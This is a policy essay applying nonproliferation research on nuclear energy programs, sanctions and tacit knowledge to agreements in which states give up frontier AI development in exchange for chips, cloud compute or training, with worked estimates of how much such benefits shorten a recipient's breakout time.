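|---|---|---|---|
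| With an energy program | 15% | 48% | 37% |
| Without an energy program | 52% | 15% | 33% |

The agencies were much less likely to underestimate a weapons program if the country also had an energy program, but they overestimated weapons programs in such countries far more often, so they were hardly more accurate overall. Reactors seem to have made the agencies more suspicious without making them better informed. The assessments may be unrepresentative, since governments choose what to declassify.

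Suspicion can still help prevent proliferation if it leads to early pressure. But in a restraint agreement, a provider that wrongly believes a recipient is breaking out may cut it off even though it was keeping its promise. Too little suspicion is also dangerous. In 1983 the CIA found no identifiable weapons program in Iraq and thought that a weapon by the 1990s would depend on a foreign reactor. Iraq then worked on enrichment largely unnoticed.

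Countries that pursued weapons were also more likely to face American sanctions if they had an energy program. Miller found that the United States had sanctions in place in 29% of the years in which countries with energy programs pursued weapons, compared with 9% for countries without such programs.

These sanctions do more damage because nuclear power depends on imports. When Miller wrote, 31 countries had working nuclear energy programs, but only 12 made fuel rods for light water reactors, the most common type. Eleven of the 12 belonged to the Nuclear Suppliers Group, whose members agree on conditions for nuclear exports. Sweden had planned its energy program partly as a basis for building a bomb, but it came to rely on American technology, which gave the United States leverage to discourage it from building one.

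Counting sanctions probably understates their influence, because when the threat of sanctions is enough to deter a country, no sanction appears in the data. ISSF, a forum for security scholars, notes in a roundtable on Miller's later book that leaders anticipate sanctions when they decide whether to pursue a bomb.

Four countries nevertheless acquired weapons while they had energy programs: France, India, Pakistan and South Africa. In each case the cost of sanctions was limited. The United States did not sanction France, and it waived its sanctions on India and Pakistan when other interests seemed more important. South African leaders thought sanctions over apartheid would continue even if they gave up the bomb. Dependence on imports therefore restrains a recipient only if the provider is willing to cut off supplies and the recipient believes that keeping its promise will restore them.

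The provider also needs a large enough share of the market. Miller cites a 2017 count in which American companies had won export sales for only four of the 60 reactors then under construction worldwide. The United States could still use trade, aid and security commitments, but it had lost much of its leverage as a nuclear supplier.

### Restraint with a short breakout time

A country can get much closer to a bomb without ever counting as a pursuer. Miller discusses data showing that 21 countries, 15 of them with energy programs, have built enrichment or reprocessing facilities without acquiring nuclear weapons.

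Miller considers this outcome imperfect but much better than proliferation, since a country without nuclear weapons can't start a nuclear war. Many of these countries may have stopped where they did because of the same political obstacles.

In a restraint agreement, a low rate of breakout does not show that a benefit left breakout time unchanged, or that the provider will not have to give more later. A provider might reasonably accept a recipient that could break out within a year and never does, but Miller also cites research suggesting that countries in this position gain bargaining leverage, much as Fearon's model of shifting power would predict.

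### How Miller and Fuhrmann can both be right

Fuhrmann found that civilian nuclear cooperation, including cooperation on nuclear energy, makes weapons programs more likely. Miller found no clear effect from energy programs. Both findings can be true because a country can sign an agreement on nuclear power and never build a power station.

Miller lists 24 countries in Fuhrmann's data that signed nuclear cooperation agreements but had no nuclear energy program. Five of them (Australia, Egypt, Iraq, Libya and Syria) also pursued nuclear weapons. A study of agreements counts these five as countries that cooperated, while a study of power reactors counts them as countries without energy programs. The same weapons programs can therefore raise the apparent risk of cooperation while making energy programs look safe. How much this explains the studies' different findings depends on timing, since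 an agreement signed after a country began pursuing weapons could not have caused that pursuit.

The two forms of assistance may also have different effects. A power station is expensive, attracts attention and needs fuel for decades. A training course or a research reactor provides useful skills, but losing further help of that kind would barely affect the economy. Miller suggests that the political obstacles to proliferation are therefore much stronger for energy programs.

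If so, price is a poor guide to risk, as it was with India's heavy water. A modest training program could be riskier than a large data center if the program leaves skills behind and gives the provider of AI benefits nothing important to withhold, even though the provider might worry more about the data center because it costs more.

### What fifteen weapons programs can show

Nuclear weapons programs are so rare that a single case can change a result. In the table of yearly rates above, four programs began in countries with a power reactor operating or under construction. One of the four was Iran's, but construction of Iran's first power reactor had stopped by the time its weapons program began, so a researcher could reasonably count Iran as a country without an energy program.

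Moving that one start to the other group changes the rates from 0.51% and 0.20% to 0.38% and 0.22%. Countries with energy programs are then 1.7 times as likely to start a weapons program, rather than 2.5 times. The comparison of working reactors is even more fragile, because the group with working reactors has only one start. A second would have doubled that group's rate to 0.34% and made its countries look more likely than the rest to start a weapons program.

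Miller found the same sensitivity in a regression without economic controls. If energy programs had no effect, a difference as large as the one in the data would appear about 9% of the time. Excluding Iran from the data raises that figure to about 26%.

The results on acquisition depend heavily on how North Korea is coded. It had a power reactor under construction for about a year as part of a deal with the United States, but work stopped before it tested a weapon. Miller codes it as having no energy program, which gives success rates of 44% for countries with energy programs and 38% for those without. If North Korea counts as having one, the rates become 50% and 29%. With another scholar's list of weapons programs, countries without energy programs succeeded more often, 60% to 50%, but recoding North Korea reverses that order.

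Kroenig's main finding remains statistically significant when China, Israel or Pakistan is removed from the data, but not when any two of them are. Kroenig does not find this surprising, since removing two leaves only one country that received sensitive assistance and acquired weapons. With all three included, the standard error implies a 95% confidence interval from about 2 to 28 times the risk. The evidence supports the direction of the effect fairly well but leaves its size uncertain.

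A statistically insignificant result doesn't prove that there is no effect. Miller acknowledges that the tests have limited power to detect one, and relies partly on most of the estimates being small or negative. This is good evidence that energy programs don't have a very large effect, but an increase of 40% or so remains possible.

Researchers have also tested many possible predictors of proliferation. Miller cites a review by Mark Bell which shows that the statistical literature has identified more than 30 supposedly significant ones. The data include only 15 weapons program starts, so there are more than two predictors for each. Some of them probably fit the history of a few countries and would help little in predicting the next case.

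Relative risks can also mislead when the event is rare. A state with a 0.1% chance of acquiring weapons in any year would have about a 2% chance over 20 years. Assistance that multiplies the yearly risk by eight would raise the 20-year chance to about 15%, which is a serious increase, but about 85% of such recipients would still have no weapons. In Kroenig's data, nine of the 12 recipients of sensitive assistance had not acquired weapons by 2000.

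### Who asks for aid and who receives it

Governments that want weapons may seek more help, a problem that also affects the case histories and that a larger sample would not solve. Suppliers also choose whom to help, and either kind of selection can produce a misleading comparison.

Each row of the table describes 100 hypothetical countries, 20 of which want nuclear weapons. Without aid, 40% of those 20 start a weapons program. The other 80 never start one, with or without aid. In the first row, 15 of the 20 obtain civilian aid, along with 20 of the others, and the aid has no effect. In the second row, suppliers turn most of the 20 away, so only five obtain aid, along with 30 of the others, and the aid doubles the chance that a country that wants weapons will start a program.

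| Who receives aid | True effect of the aid | Recipients that start a program | Other countries that start one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mostly countries that want weapons | None | 6 of 35 (17%) | 2 of 65 (3%) |
| Few countries that want weapons | Doubles their chance | 4 of 35 (11%) | 6 of 65 (9%) |

Harmless aid looks very dangerous in the first case, and dangerous aid looks almost harmless in the second.

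Both kinds of selection have probably occurred. In a separate study of why suppliers provide civilian aid, Fuhrmann found that they favor their allies, the enemies of their enemies and, if the supplier is a democracy, other democracies. Kroenig notes that suppliers of sensitive assistance also favor countries that share an enemy with them. A country with a powerful enemy has more reason to want a bomb, even if no one helps it.

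To make the comparison fairer, Kroenig matched recipients with similar countries that had received no sensitive assistance. The recipients' estimated risk rose to almost 13 times that of the matched countries, but the confidence interval widened to between roughly 2 and 96 times. Matching makes it less likely that wealth or an open rivalry explains the result. It can't rule out that the recipients wanted weapons more, because researchers can't adjust for a leader's private wishes as they can for rivalries and alliances.

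For energy programs, the main worry is that suppliers refused reactors to the riskiest countries. Miller found only two attempts to do this, against Libya and Iran, and only the one against Libya succeeded. Both countries had already begun weapons programs. Countries with energy programs were not obviously easier to pressure, since they traded less and were less likely to receive American aid. But they were more likely to have nuclear-armed allies, which may have reduced their need for a bomb.

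Measuring assistance a year before the outcome, as Miller does for reactors, removes some cases in which the weapons program came first, but not cases like Sweden, where officials had a possible bomb in mind when they planned the energy program years earlier.

### When an offer lowers the number of weapons states

A provider also needs to know whether the offer of aid persuades countries to accept restraint in the first place, which even a perfect estimate of how aid affects a recipient would not show. In *Supply to Deny* (2020), Rebecca Davis Gibbons argues that offers of nuclear assistance helped the United States bring countries into nonproliferation agreements.

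An inducement can make each member more capable and still reduce the number of countries with weapons. Suppose that 50 countries each have a 10% chance of starting a weapons program. Joining an agreement cuts this chance to 4%, because members accept inspections and would lose more by breaking out. Aid raises a member's chance from 4% to 6%. Without an offer of aid, 15 countries join.

| Offer | Members | Chance for each member | Expected weapons programs |
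|---|---|---|---|
| No aid | 15 | 4% | 4.1 |
| Aid, which brings in 25 more countries | 40 | 6% | 3.4 |
| Aid, which brings in nobody new | 15 | 6% | 4.4 |

A study comparing members with and without aid would correctly find that aid raises the risk by half. In the second row, the offer is still worthwhile. It has to bring in at least eight more countries to offset the extra risk from those that would have joined anyway.

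The result therefore depends on why countries joined. Swango argues that the NPT was not a trade of assistance for restraint. If most countries joined because they did not want weapons or wanted the treaty to bind their neighbors, the third row is closer to the truth, and aid made them more capable without inducing any restraint.

Kroenig found that members of the NPT were less likely to acquire nuclear weapons. This could be because the treaty worked, or because countries with no interest in weapons were the most willing to sign. Evidence that a country joined or stayed because it was offered aid is more useful, but much harder to get from a table of treaty members.

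A provider could also offer aid only to countries that would otherwise stay out. In the example, aid to these 25 countries reduces the expected number of weapons programs by one, while aid to the 15 that would join anyway increases it by 0.3 and achieves nothing. The provider would have to be able to tell the two groups apart, however, and every country would have a reason to pretend to be reluctant.

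### Which findings carry over to AI

These effect sizes do not apply to AI. The eightfold increase comes from help with enrichment plants and weapon designs in the 20th century, and nobody knows the equivalent figure for a shipment of chips.

Help with the hardest step is probably especially dangerous in AI too. In nuclear programs, that step is usually producing weapons-grade material, and Kroenig could rely on broad scientific agreement about which facilities are sensitive. No comparable agreement exists for AI, but the best candidates for sensitive assistance are the weights of frontier models and hands-on help with frontier training.

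Domestic industry probably matters for AI too. A recipient with its own AI companies, engineers and power supply can do more with any benefit, and it may also be able to break out without one. The relevant comparison is therefore between a recipient's breakout time with and without the benefit, rather than between recipients and non-recipients.

Selection should be at least as serious a problem for AI as for nuclear assistance. The governments most interested in frontier AI are likely to ask for chips and training rather than cash or hosted access. Under a proposal like O'Keefe's, which lets recipients choose among benefits, that choice would give the provider only weak evidence of their intentions, because a government with no plan to break out may also want chips that a foreign company can't switch off.

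Security guarantees are a possible alternative to benefits that build capacity. Gartzke and Kroenig report a study by Philipp Bleek and Eric Lorber, which found that countries protected by a nuclear power were less likely to explore, pursue or acquire nuclear weapons. A similar promise could help restrain a country that wants frontier AI mainly because it fears a rival, but it would do less to restrain one that wants the economic gains.

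Miller's finding about detection depends much more on nuclear technology. Inspectors can account for reactor fuel, and a country with only a few reactors will find it hard to justify enrichment and reprocessing economically. A large data center may look the same whether it is serving hospitals or training a forbidden model. A provider can't assume that a bigger civilian AI program will make cheating easier to detect unless the agreement includes a way to check what the chips are doing.

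The finding about sanctions applies to AI only if supply is concentrated and the recipient needs further deliveries. Advanced chips come from a few countries, so a threat to stop delivering them could be as powerful as a threat to stop delivering reactor fuel. But a data center keeps working without new chips, unlike a reactor, which shuts down without fuel.

Sanctions may also have less time to work against an AI program than against a nuclear one. Miller argues that even when American sanctions did not force a country to stop its nuclear program, they could slow it enough for a new leader, a safer region or a better offer to change the country's course. Such a delay helps when a weapons program takes ten years, but a recipient only months from frontier AI could finish before sanctions had much effect.

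## What shared chips and cloud computing add

Analysts can estimate how much a shipment of chips would add to a recipient's training capacity, because chipmakers publish the speed of their chips and researchers have estimated how much computation recent models required. It is harder to estimate how far the shipment would shorten the recipient's breakout time, which can't be inferred from the nuclear record.

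### From chips to training runs

The computation in a training run is

operations = chips × operations per second × share of peak speed achieved × seconds

Nvidia's H100 chip can perform about 10^15 operations per second in the 16-bit arithmetic that developers often use for training. Chips lose time waiting for data, so a well-run cluster might achieve 40% of that speed. Over 90 days, or about 7.8 million seconds, 10,000 H100s would then perform

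10,000 × 10^15 × 0.4 × 7.8 million ≈ 3 × 10^25 operations

Cottier and Bye (2026) count one of Nvidia's newer B300 chips as about 2.5 H100s in *What Huawei’s Horinger data center reveals about China’s compute gap*, a post from the research group Epoch AI. If the 20,000 advanced chips that the hypothetical country received for its hospitals, universities and ministries were B300s, they would be equivalent to about 50,000 H100s and could perform about 1.6 × 10^26 operations in 90 days.

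How much compute cloud credits provide depends on the rental price. A B300 cost $7.72 an hour at the end of October and $7.19 in November, according to an index quoted in The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026). At the lower price, $100 million buys 13.9 million chip-hours, or about 6,400 B300s for 90 days, which is enough for 5 × 10^25 operations.

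These totals come closer to the training compute of some frontier models than of others. The largest known training run, for xAI's Grok 4, took about 5 × 10^26 operations by Epoch AI's estimate. Many strong models have needed far less. *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), a LessWrong post of December 5, cites a statement by Anthropic that most of the Claude models it released in 2026 used no more than 10^26 operations, and many considerably less. A reply to the post points out that Anthropic's largest models may have used more.

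| Benefit | Equivalent in H100s | Operations in 90 days | To reach 10^26 | To reach 5 × 10^26 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 H100s | 10,000 | 3.1 × 10^25 | 289 days | 4 years |
| $100 million of B300 rental | 16,100 | 5.0 × 10^25 | $200 million | $1 billion |
| 20,000 B300s | 50,000 | 1.6 × 10^26 | 58 days | 289 days |
| 100,000 B300s | 250,000 | 7.8 × 10^26 | 12 days | 58 days |

These estimates could easily be wrong by a factor of two in either direction. An inexperienced team might achieve only 20% of peak speed, which would double the estimated times, while training in 8-bit arithmetic could roughly halve them. Comparing chips by processing speed, as ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* does, also leaves out differences in memory and networking.

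The recipient's knowledge is a larger uncertainty. Anthropic needed 10^26 operations or less with its own training methods, and a country with worse methods would need more. Developers also run many experiments before the final training run. If these took three times as much compute as the final run, the 58 days in the third row would become 232. The times in the table are therefore closer to minimum breakout times for a recipient that already has everything except compute.

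Credits can be more dangerous than they look because the recipient can spend them quickly. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* puts the capital cost of a Chinese data center equivalent to 81,000 H100s at $6.4 billion, or about $79,000 per H100. At that price, $100 million would buy the equivalent of fewer than 1,300 H100s, while the same amount in credits would rent 16,100 for 90 days. The purchased chips would take about three years to perform as many operations as the rented ones, even ignoring running costs. A provider worried about a quick breakout should therefore be wary of a large unspent credit balance, although purchased chips are the greater concern over a longer period.

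### Running models takes compute too

A recipient cannot train on chips that are busy serving hospitals and ministries. If the country with 20,000 B300s used all of them for training, it could reach 10^26 operations in 58 days, but its public services would have to stop and the provider would probably notice. Training on a fifth of the chips would take 289 days and be much easier to hide.

Running a model can also contribute to AI research. A model that uses 100 billion parameters for each token, or word fragment, needs about 2 × 10^11 operations per token. At 10% of peak speed, the 20,000 B300s could produce about 25 million tokens a second, enough for 500,000 AI agents at 50 tokens a second each. This estimate is rough, partly because memory often limits running a model more than processing speed does. The agents could process tax returns or search for better training methods, and a rule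 that limited only the size of training runs would permit both.

This is one reason total compute matters even to a country that already has good models. RAND's *China's AI Models Are Closing the Gap* (2025) argued that the United States would keep an important advantage even if Chinese models matched American ones, because it owned far more chips and better ones. If a recipient already has a strong model when a provider gives it chips, it may be able to use them to run copies of that model as researchers, as well as to train new models.

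### What remains when supply stops

Chips can sit in the recipient's country without being under its control, so there are at least three arrangements to compare.

| Arrangement | Who can switch off the chips | What the recipient keeps after a cutoff |
|---|---|---|
| Recipient owns and runs the chips | The recipient | Chips, data center, power supply, operating experience, trained models |
| Foreign company runs chips in the recipient's country | The company, unless the recipient seizes the site | Data center and power supply, trained models, and perhaps the chips |
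| Recipient rents chips abroad | The company or its government | Trained models and experience of using large clusters |

A model trained on rented chips still works after the rental ends if the recipient has saved a copy, and the recipient's engineers still know how they trained it. Rented compute is also good enough for frontier work. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026), which covers five of the largest frontier developers, reports that some of them mainly use compute rented from other companies.

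Owned chips lose value at very different rates depending on what the agreement forbids. World AI computing capacity has grown about 3.3-fold a year since 2022 (Emberson, *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months*). At that pace, a fixed stock of chips' share of the world total would fall to about 3% of its original level in three years. Growth may be slowing, since the capacity added each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024 (Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). If the total grew at this slower rate, the share would still fall to about 6% of its original level in three years.

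The chips would not slow down, however. If a tenth of the 20,000 B300s fail each year and the recipient can't replace them, 73% will still work after three years. The table shows how long the remaining chips would need if better training methods also halve the compute needed for any given capability each year, and the recipient learns these methods from published research.

| Goal | At delivery | Three years later |
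|---|---|---|
| Match a model that first took 10^26 operations | 58 days | 10 days |
| Match the largest training run, if it grows fivefold a year | 289 days | About 136 years |

The fivefold growth is Epoch AI's estimate for frontier language models since 2020. Belfield's argument about obsolescence fits the second row. In the first row, where the limit is fixed, chips can be more dangerous at three years old than when they were new, because the target has become easier to reach.

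A recipient also keeps the building that houses the chips. A country could refill a data center built for American chips with chips from another supplier, although it might have to replace some of the power and cooling equipment. At Huawei's campus in Horinger, Inner Mongolia, three of the buildings now contain Huawei's Ascend 910C chips or a mix of older models, and a newer one will use the Ascend 950. Data centers on the campus took about two years on average from the start of the building's shell to full operation, according to Epoch AI. A provider that had financed a site would have saved the country much of that time.

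The power supply may matter even more in a country with a weak grid. The three working Horinger buildings can supply about 170 megawatts to their computing equipment. China has relatively plentiful electricity, which Yew and Wen (2026) say in *In the AI race with the US, this is the one advantage* could help it narrow its gap with the United States. Elsewhere, a new power plant could be the part of an AI aid package that the recipient would find hardest to provide itself.

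### Chinese laboratories and overseas data centers

Chinese AI companies have given researchers an unplanned test of what rented compute adds. For years, American export controls restricted shipments of advanced chips to China but allowed Chinese companies to use the same chips in other countries. The US government had said in 2009, and again in 2014, that its export rules did not cover cloud computing, as the law firm Wiley explains in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026).

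That changed on November 19, 2026. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) describes a new rule that requires a license for advanced chips if the exporter knows they will go to a data center providing "significant" compute to companies headquartered in China and certain other countries. The requirement also covers chips already in a data center if the operator later starts using them to provide such compute. The rule counts the combined compute of linked data centers, so a customer can't avoid the requirement by splitting its work among them.

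The US government's threshold is 12 million units of total processing performance, a measure that multiplies a chip's speed by the number of bits it processes at a time. An H100 scores about 15,800, so the threshold equals about 760 H100s. At 40% of peak speed, these would need more than ten years to perform 10^26 operations. The threshold is therefore far below what a company would need to train a frontier model in a reasonable time. A provider of cloud credits could set a similarly low limit to support ordinary civilian uses without allowing frontier training.

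Moonshot AI, the Beijing company behind the Kimi models, is especially exposed. *US Chip Curbs Are Stalling China's Next AI Models* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the company rents its training compute and prefers overseas providers. In July it was seeking more Nvidia Blackwell chips for Kimi K4, a model significantly larger than its predecessor, according to *Moonshot AI reportedly eyes more Nvidia Blackwell chips for Kimi K4* (Chen, 2026). After the rule appeared, Moonshot gave up a $150 million contract to rent Blackwell chips in Indonesia, according to *TSMC and Samsung restrict chips to China; Moonshot cancels US$ 150 million* (Radar Digital, 2026). At November's market price, that sum would have bought about 7.5 × 10^25 operations, three-quarters of what a 10^26-operation training run needs.

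Moonshot expects the time between its major releases to grow from six months to a year or more if it loses all overseas access, according to unnamed sources cited in The Business Times. In the simple breakout formula, halving the yearly gain in capacity from 10 units to 5 would double breakout time from six years to twelve. By the same reasoning, giving a similar recipient access to rented compute might halve its breakout time. But release frequency is a poor measure of progress, because a company that releases half as often may improve more with each release.

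Evidence from other companies supports the same conclusion, but it is more complicated. Z.AI planned to release a model with about 3 trillion parameters in November but may not until 2027, partly because of the new rule and partly because American companies have become better at preventing distillation. In the meantime, it released a model with 750 billion parameters, which it says can match models about three times as large. Companies short of compute can evidently adapt, and the methods they develop would remain useful if compute became plentiful again.

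Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, reports that Chinese models could fall as much as nine months behind their competitors. It's too early to test such forecasts. The rule gives data centers that already served Chinese companies 90 days to obtain a license, so some of this access may continue until mid-February 2027. The estimate for Moonshot also comes from unnamed sources, and Moonshot might find other chips.

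China had accepted no restraint in return for access to these chips. Its laboratories' experience is therefore evidence about how much capacity rented compute provides, but offers little evidence about whether a government would keep a promise of restraint to avoid losing access.

The 90-day period shows a practical limit on the provider's ability to stop a breakout. A cloud company can close an account in minutes, but a government may need weeks to discover what a customer is doing, agree on a response and give notice. If a recipient had rented the equivalent of 50,000 H100s, it could finish a 10^26 FLOP training run in less than two months, before the 90 days were over. Rented compute is safer than owned compute only if the provider can detect misuse and act on it before the recipient finishes training a model.

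### Foreign-run data centers in the Gulf

The Gulf states are trying the middle arrangement, in which foreign companies run chips on Gulf soil. The best-known example is Stargate UAE, a planned one-gigawatt data center in Abu Dhabi. OpenAI and its partners announced in May 2025 that the Emirati company G42 would build it and OpenAI and Oracle would operate it.

This gives the American side day-to-day control of the computing. If the two countries fell out, the operators could stop work and withdraw their staff, and the Emirati government could respond by seizing the site. It would then have a power supply, a very large building and perhaps many advanced chips, but it would need its own engineers to run them and could not expect further deliveries.

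Future deliveries also depend on the US government. Morrison Foerster reports that the November rule restores license requirements for advanced chips going to several groups of countries, including the United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia. It adds requirements for Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand because buyers there might divert chips to China, but exempts many deliveries to companies headquartered in the United States. For those five countries, the US government is evidently more concerned with who runs a data center than with its location.

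American control makes these projects safer than an outright gift of chips, but less valuable to a country that wants technological independence. A government asked to give up frontier AI might reasonably refuse to also let the provider's companies control its most important computing. Recipients that place more value on independence are therefore more likely to demand the type of compute that leaves them most able to break out.

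### Does supply create dependence or capacity?

Some analysts argue that selling chips to a rival keeps it dependent on foreign technology, and that refusing to sell gives it a reason to make its own. Horowitz and Kahn (2025), in *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance*, argue that export controls encourage substitution and give the country that imposes them only limited time before competitors catch up. They also note reports of large-scale smuggling. Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, cites trade data suggesting that smugglers sent $3 billion of chips to China through Malaysia.

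Software is a large part of the case for dependence. Nvidia's programming tools are mature, while those for Chinese chips tend to have bugs and poor documentation. Epoch AI's *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute* therefore predicts that Chinese developers will keep training on Western chips for at least the next few years when they can get them, and will accept the extra cost of domestic chips when they can't. Each laboratory that switches will give Chinese chipmakers another customer and more help in fixing their software.

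There are signs that this is happening. Alibaba was expanding its use of chips it designed in the week the November rule took effect, according to Radar Digital. DeepSeek said in December that Huawei's Ascend 950 chips already handle substantial live traffic for one of its models, TechNode reported. The food delivery company Meituan says it trained a trillion-parameter model on 50,000 Chinese chips, a claim that Tech Buzz China's *The DeepSeek Leak and China’s AI Hardware Claims* examines. Switching to new hardware is generally easier for running a finished model than for training one. SemiAnalysis' *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* found that using Huawei chips had delayed the training of an earlier DeepSeek model.

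Those who regard compute as the binding constraint cite estimates of how much China has. Cottier and Bye used satellite images of cooling equipment to estimate the power available at Horinger, and combined this with figures on Huawei's chip sales. They concluded that the site has computing power equivalent to about 81,000 H100s, with a 90% confidence interval of 36,000 to 141,000. Horinger is probably one of the largest AI data centers in China, but it has only about 7% of the capacity of the world's largest, Colossus 2 in Tennessee.

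Running at 40% of peak speed for 90 days, Horinger could perform about 2.5 × 10^26 operations and Colossus 2 about 3.5 × 10^27. China is therefore at a large disadvantage in a race to build the biggest models, but a single Chinese site could already train a model as large as most of Anthropic's 2026 releases. A restraint agreement that China joined today would have to deal with this existing capacity before anyone shipped a chip.

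China seems to lack chips much more than data centers. *The Chinese AI Infrastructure Boom* (Everlyn, Patel and Schaabi, 2026) reports that China has more than 24 gigawatts of data centers of all types, compared with 56 in the United States, or about 43% as much. But Bogaart and colleagues report that about 10% of the world's AI compute since 2022 has gone to China and 72% to the United States, which gives China only about 14% as much. Each additional chip adds more for a recipient in this position than for one that also lacks data centers.

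Domestic production is unlikely to close China's chip gap soon. Somala and Bye (2026), in *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?*, expect Huawei to improve substantially by 2030 but consider it unlikely to catch up, because export controls limit its main ways of increasing production. One bottleneck is high-bandwidth memory, which AI chips need to move data quickly. Epoch AI projects that Nvidia will have 73 times as much usable memory as Huawei in 2026 and 11 times as much in 2028. But Nvidia's advantage in compute per gigabyte of memory should grow from nearly three times to nine over the same period, as China falls further behind in chip design and manufacturing.

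CFR's *China's AI Chip Deficit* calculates that exporting three million of Nvidia's H200 chips to China in 2026 would give it more AI compute than it could produce domestically until 2028 or 2029. An H200 has the same processing speed as an H100, so such a sale would equal about 37 Horingers.

The two sides disagree more about timing than about these facts. Chip sales can increase a recipient's capacity now and also delay its own chip industry. For a restraint agreement, the added capacity usually matters more, because a training run takes months and a chip industry takes many years to build.

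Selling chips to China may also do little to delay its domestic chip industry. Hugging Face's *On the Shifting Global Compute Landscape* notes that China was developing its own chips years before the current AI boom, and SemiAnalysis argues that Beijing is determined to secure its own supply. If the government would subsidize Huawei whether or not Nvidia could sell in China, sales would mostly add to China's computing capacity. But keeping private customers on Nvidia's chips could slow Huawei considerably if their demand determines how quickly it improves. The evidence does not settle how much government support and private demand each matter.

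The provider may also depend on the recipient. SemiAnalysis reports that the US commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, said the United States had to resume sales of Nvidia chips to get China to restart shipments of essential materials. A provider that plans to punish a breakout by stopping supplies needs to know what the recipient could withhold in return.

Unlike China, most possible recipients can't respond to a refusal by building a domestic rival to Nvidia. The main risk of refusing a middle-income country without a chip industry is that it will find another supplier, as India did in 1982 when France took over the fuel supply for Tarapur. Huawei could eventually become that supplier for AI chips, but in September 2026 it shelved plans to sell them abroad because demand in China exceeded supply (Shilov 2026, *Huawei shelves global AI chip rollout as China's own demand outstrips supply*).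 Until Huawei or another company has chips to spare, the United States and its allies will have more leverage over such countries than nuclear suppliers had over India.

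## What training, joint research and model access add

A provider that falls out with a recipient can stop delivering chips and close cloud accounts, but it can't take back what it has taught. The number of skilled people can also grow after the teaching ends. Suppose a provider trains 300 engineers. Each year a tenth of them retire, emigrate or change jobs, and every four who remain train one new colleague. The group then grows by 12.5% a year, to about 427 after three years. Over the same period, a stock of chips that loses a tenth each year would shrink to 73% of its original size.

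The value of training also depends partly on how much frontier AI knowledge is tacit, because knowledge that nobody has written down is hard to get any other way.

### Tacit knowledge in weapons design

The classic study is Donald MacKenzie and Graham Spinardi's *Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons* (1995). Physics Today's *Learning to build the bomb* quotes their contrast between tacit knowledge and explicit knowledge, which people can put into words or symbols and copy. In a summary for The Independent, MacKenzie and Spinardi wrote that physicists on the wartime American bomb program expected the design to be easy once they had the plutonium or enriched uranium. Los Alamos eventually needed several thousand staff, many of them for engineering tasks the physicists had underestimated.

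Michael Dennis, in *Tacit Knowledge as a Factor in the Proliferation of WMD* (2013), collects cases in which documents alone were not enough. When the United States opened a second weapons laboratory at Livermore in 1952, its designers had access to all the explicit knowledge from Los Alamos. Their first two tests failed, and one didn't bring down the tower that held the device. Pakistan reportedly received bomb blueprints and enough enriched uranium for two weapons from China in 1982, but this seems to have done little to speed up its own program. It takes about ten years to turn an excellent astrophysicist into a good weapons designer, and the United States had only about 50 people at that level at the height of the Cold War.

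But every state in these examples eventually built a working bomb. Michael Dennis concludes that a lack of tacit knowledge makes a program slower, costlier and more likely to fail early on, but probably won't stop it.

MacKenzie and Spinardi also argued that tacit knowledge can disappear. If designers stopped working and trained no successors, a later generation would have to reinvent much of what they knew. A restraint agreement might have some of this effect, since engineers who don't train frontier models will lose touch with how to do it. But most of the related skills would stay in use. Engineers who run a large cluster for hospitals and adapt existing models for ministries practice much of what a breakout would require.

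### How much frontier AI depends on it

AI is probably easier to copy than a bomb, because developers publish many of their methods and anyone with enough chips can try them. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) gives the example of AlphaFold 2, a Google DeepMind system that predicts the shapes of proteins. A small team of academics came close to reproducing it within seven months of its release, although public information was limited. Several developers also built reasoning models, which work through a problem in steps before answering, within months of OpenAI's first one. SemiAnalysis' *Are open models catching up* describes how, in each era of language models, one laboratory jumps ahead and the others work out what it did and close the gap.

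Epoch AI finds that two Chinese developers, MiniMax and Zhipu AI (also known as Z.AI), still spend much more compute on experiments than on final training runs. If published methods were enough for followers like these, they could skip most of their experiments.

Anthropic also regards its unpublished knowledge as useful to rivals. It gave the independent evaluator METR unusual access to assess how much AI was speeding up its research. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), the company redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, to protect information that "could accelerate other AI developers." Information that a company can redact is secret rather than tacit, so a provider can keep it out of a training course. But an experienced engineer who teaches for a year will pass on a good deal of tacit judgment without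 sharing any documents.

Tacit knowledge in AI seems to be mostly about engineering. *Distillation Aint What It Used To Be* (2026), a blog post by a developer at the AI company Zyphra, discusses reinforcement learning on problems whose answers a computer can check. The hard parts of this training include designing varied tasks that the model can't cheat on and coping with errors in the automatic grading. The post argues that developers have to build these abilities themselves.

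Tacit skills can become standardized. Michael Dennis gives the example of PCR, a method for copying DNA. Each laboratory at first relied on one technician with "golden hands", but laboratories can now buy a machine that does the work. AI models may be doing something similar for AI research. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes a test called CORE-Bench, in which a model must reproduce a published paper's results from its code and data. AI systems succeeded about 20% of the time in 2024 and had essentially mastered the test fifteen months later. The test mostly measures the use of explicit knowledge, because it supplies the code and data, but an inexperienced team would once have needed a trained researcher to do this work.

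Frontier AI probably depends less on tacit knowledge than weapons design did, and that dependence is likely to fall. Hands-on training could still save a recipient a lot of trial and error today, but withholding it may not keep the recipient behind for long.

### Where trained researchers end up

The most detailed evidence about people comes from DeepSeek, the Chinese company whose R1 reasoning model nearly matched OpenAI's on some tests in early 2025. *A Deep Peek into DeepSeek AI's Talent and Implications for US Innovation* (Zegart and Johnston, 2025) studied the careers of the researchers behind DeepSeek's first five papers. It found that only 24% had any ties to the United States, and that 63% of those had spent just one year there. According to the Hoover Institution, 49 of the 201 researchers whose careers could be traced had held an American research position at some point, and only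 15 currently had an American employer.

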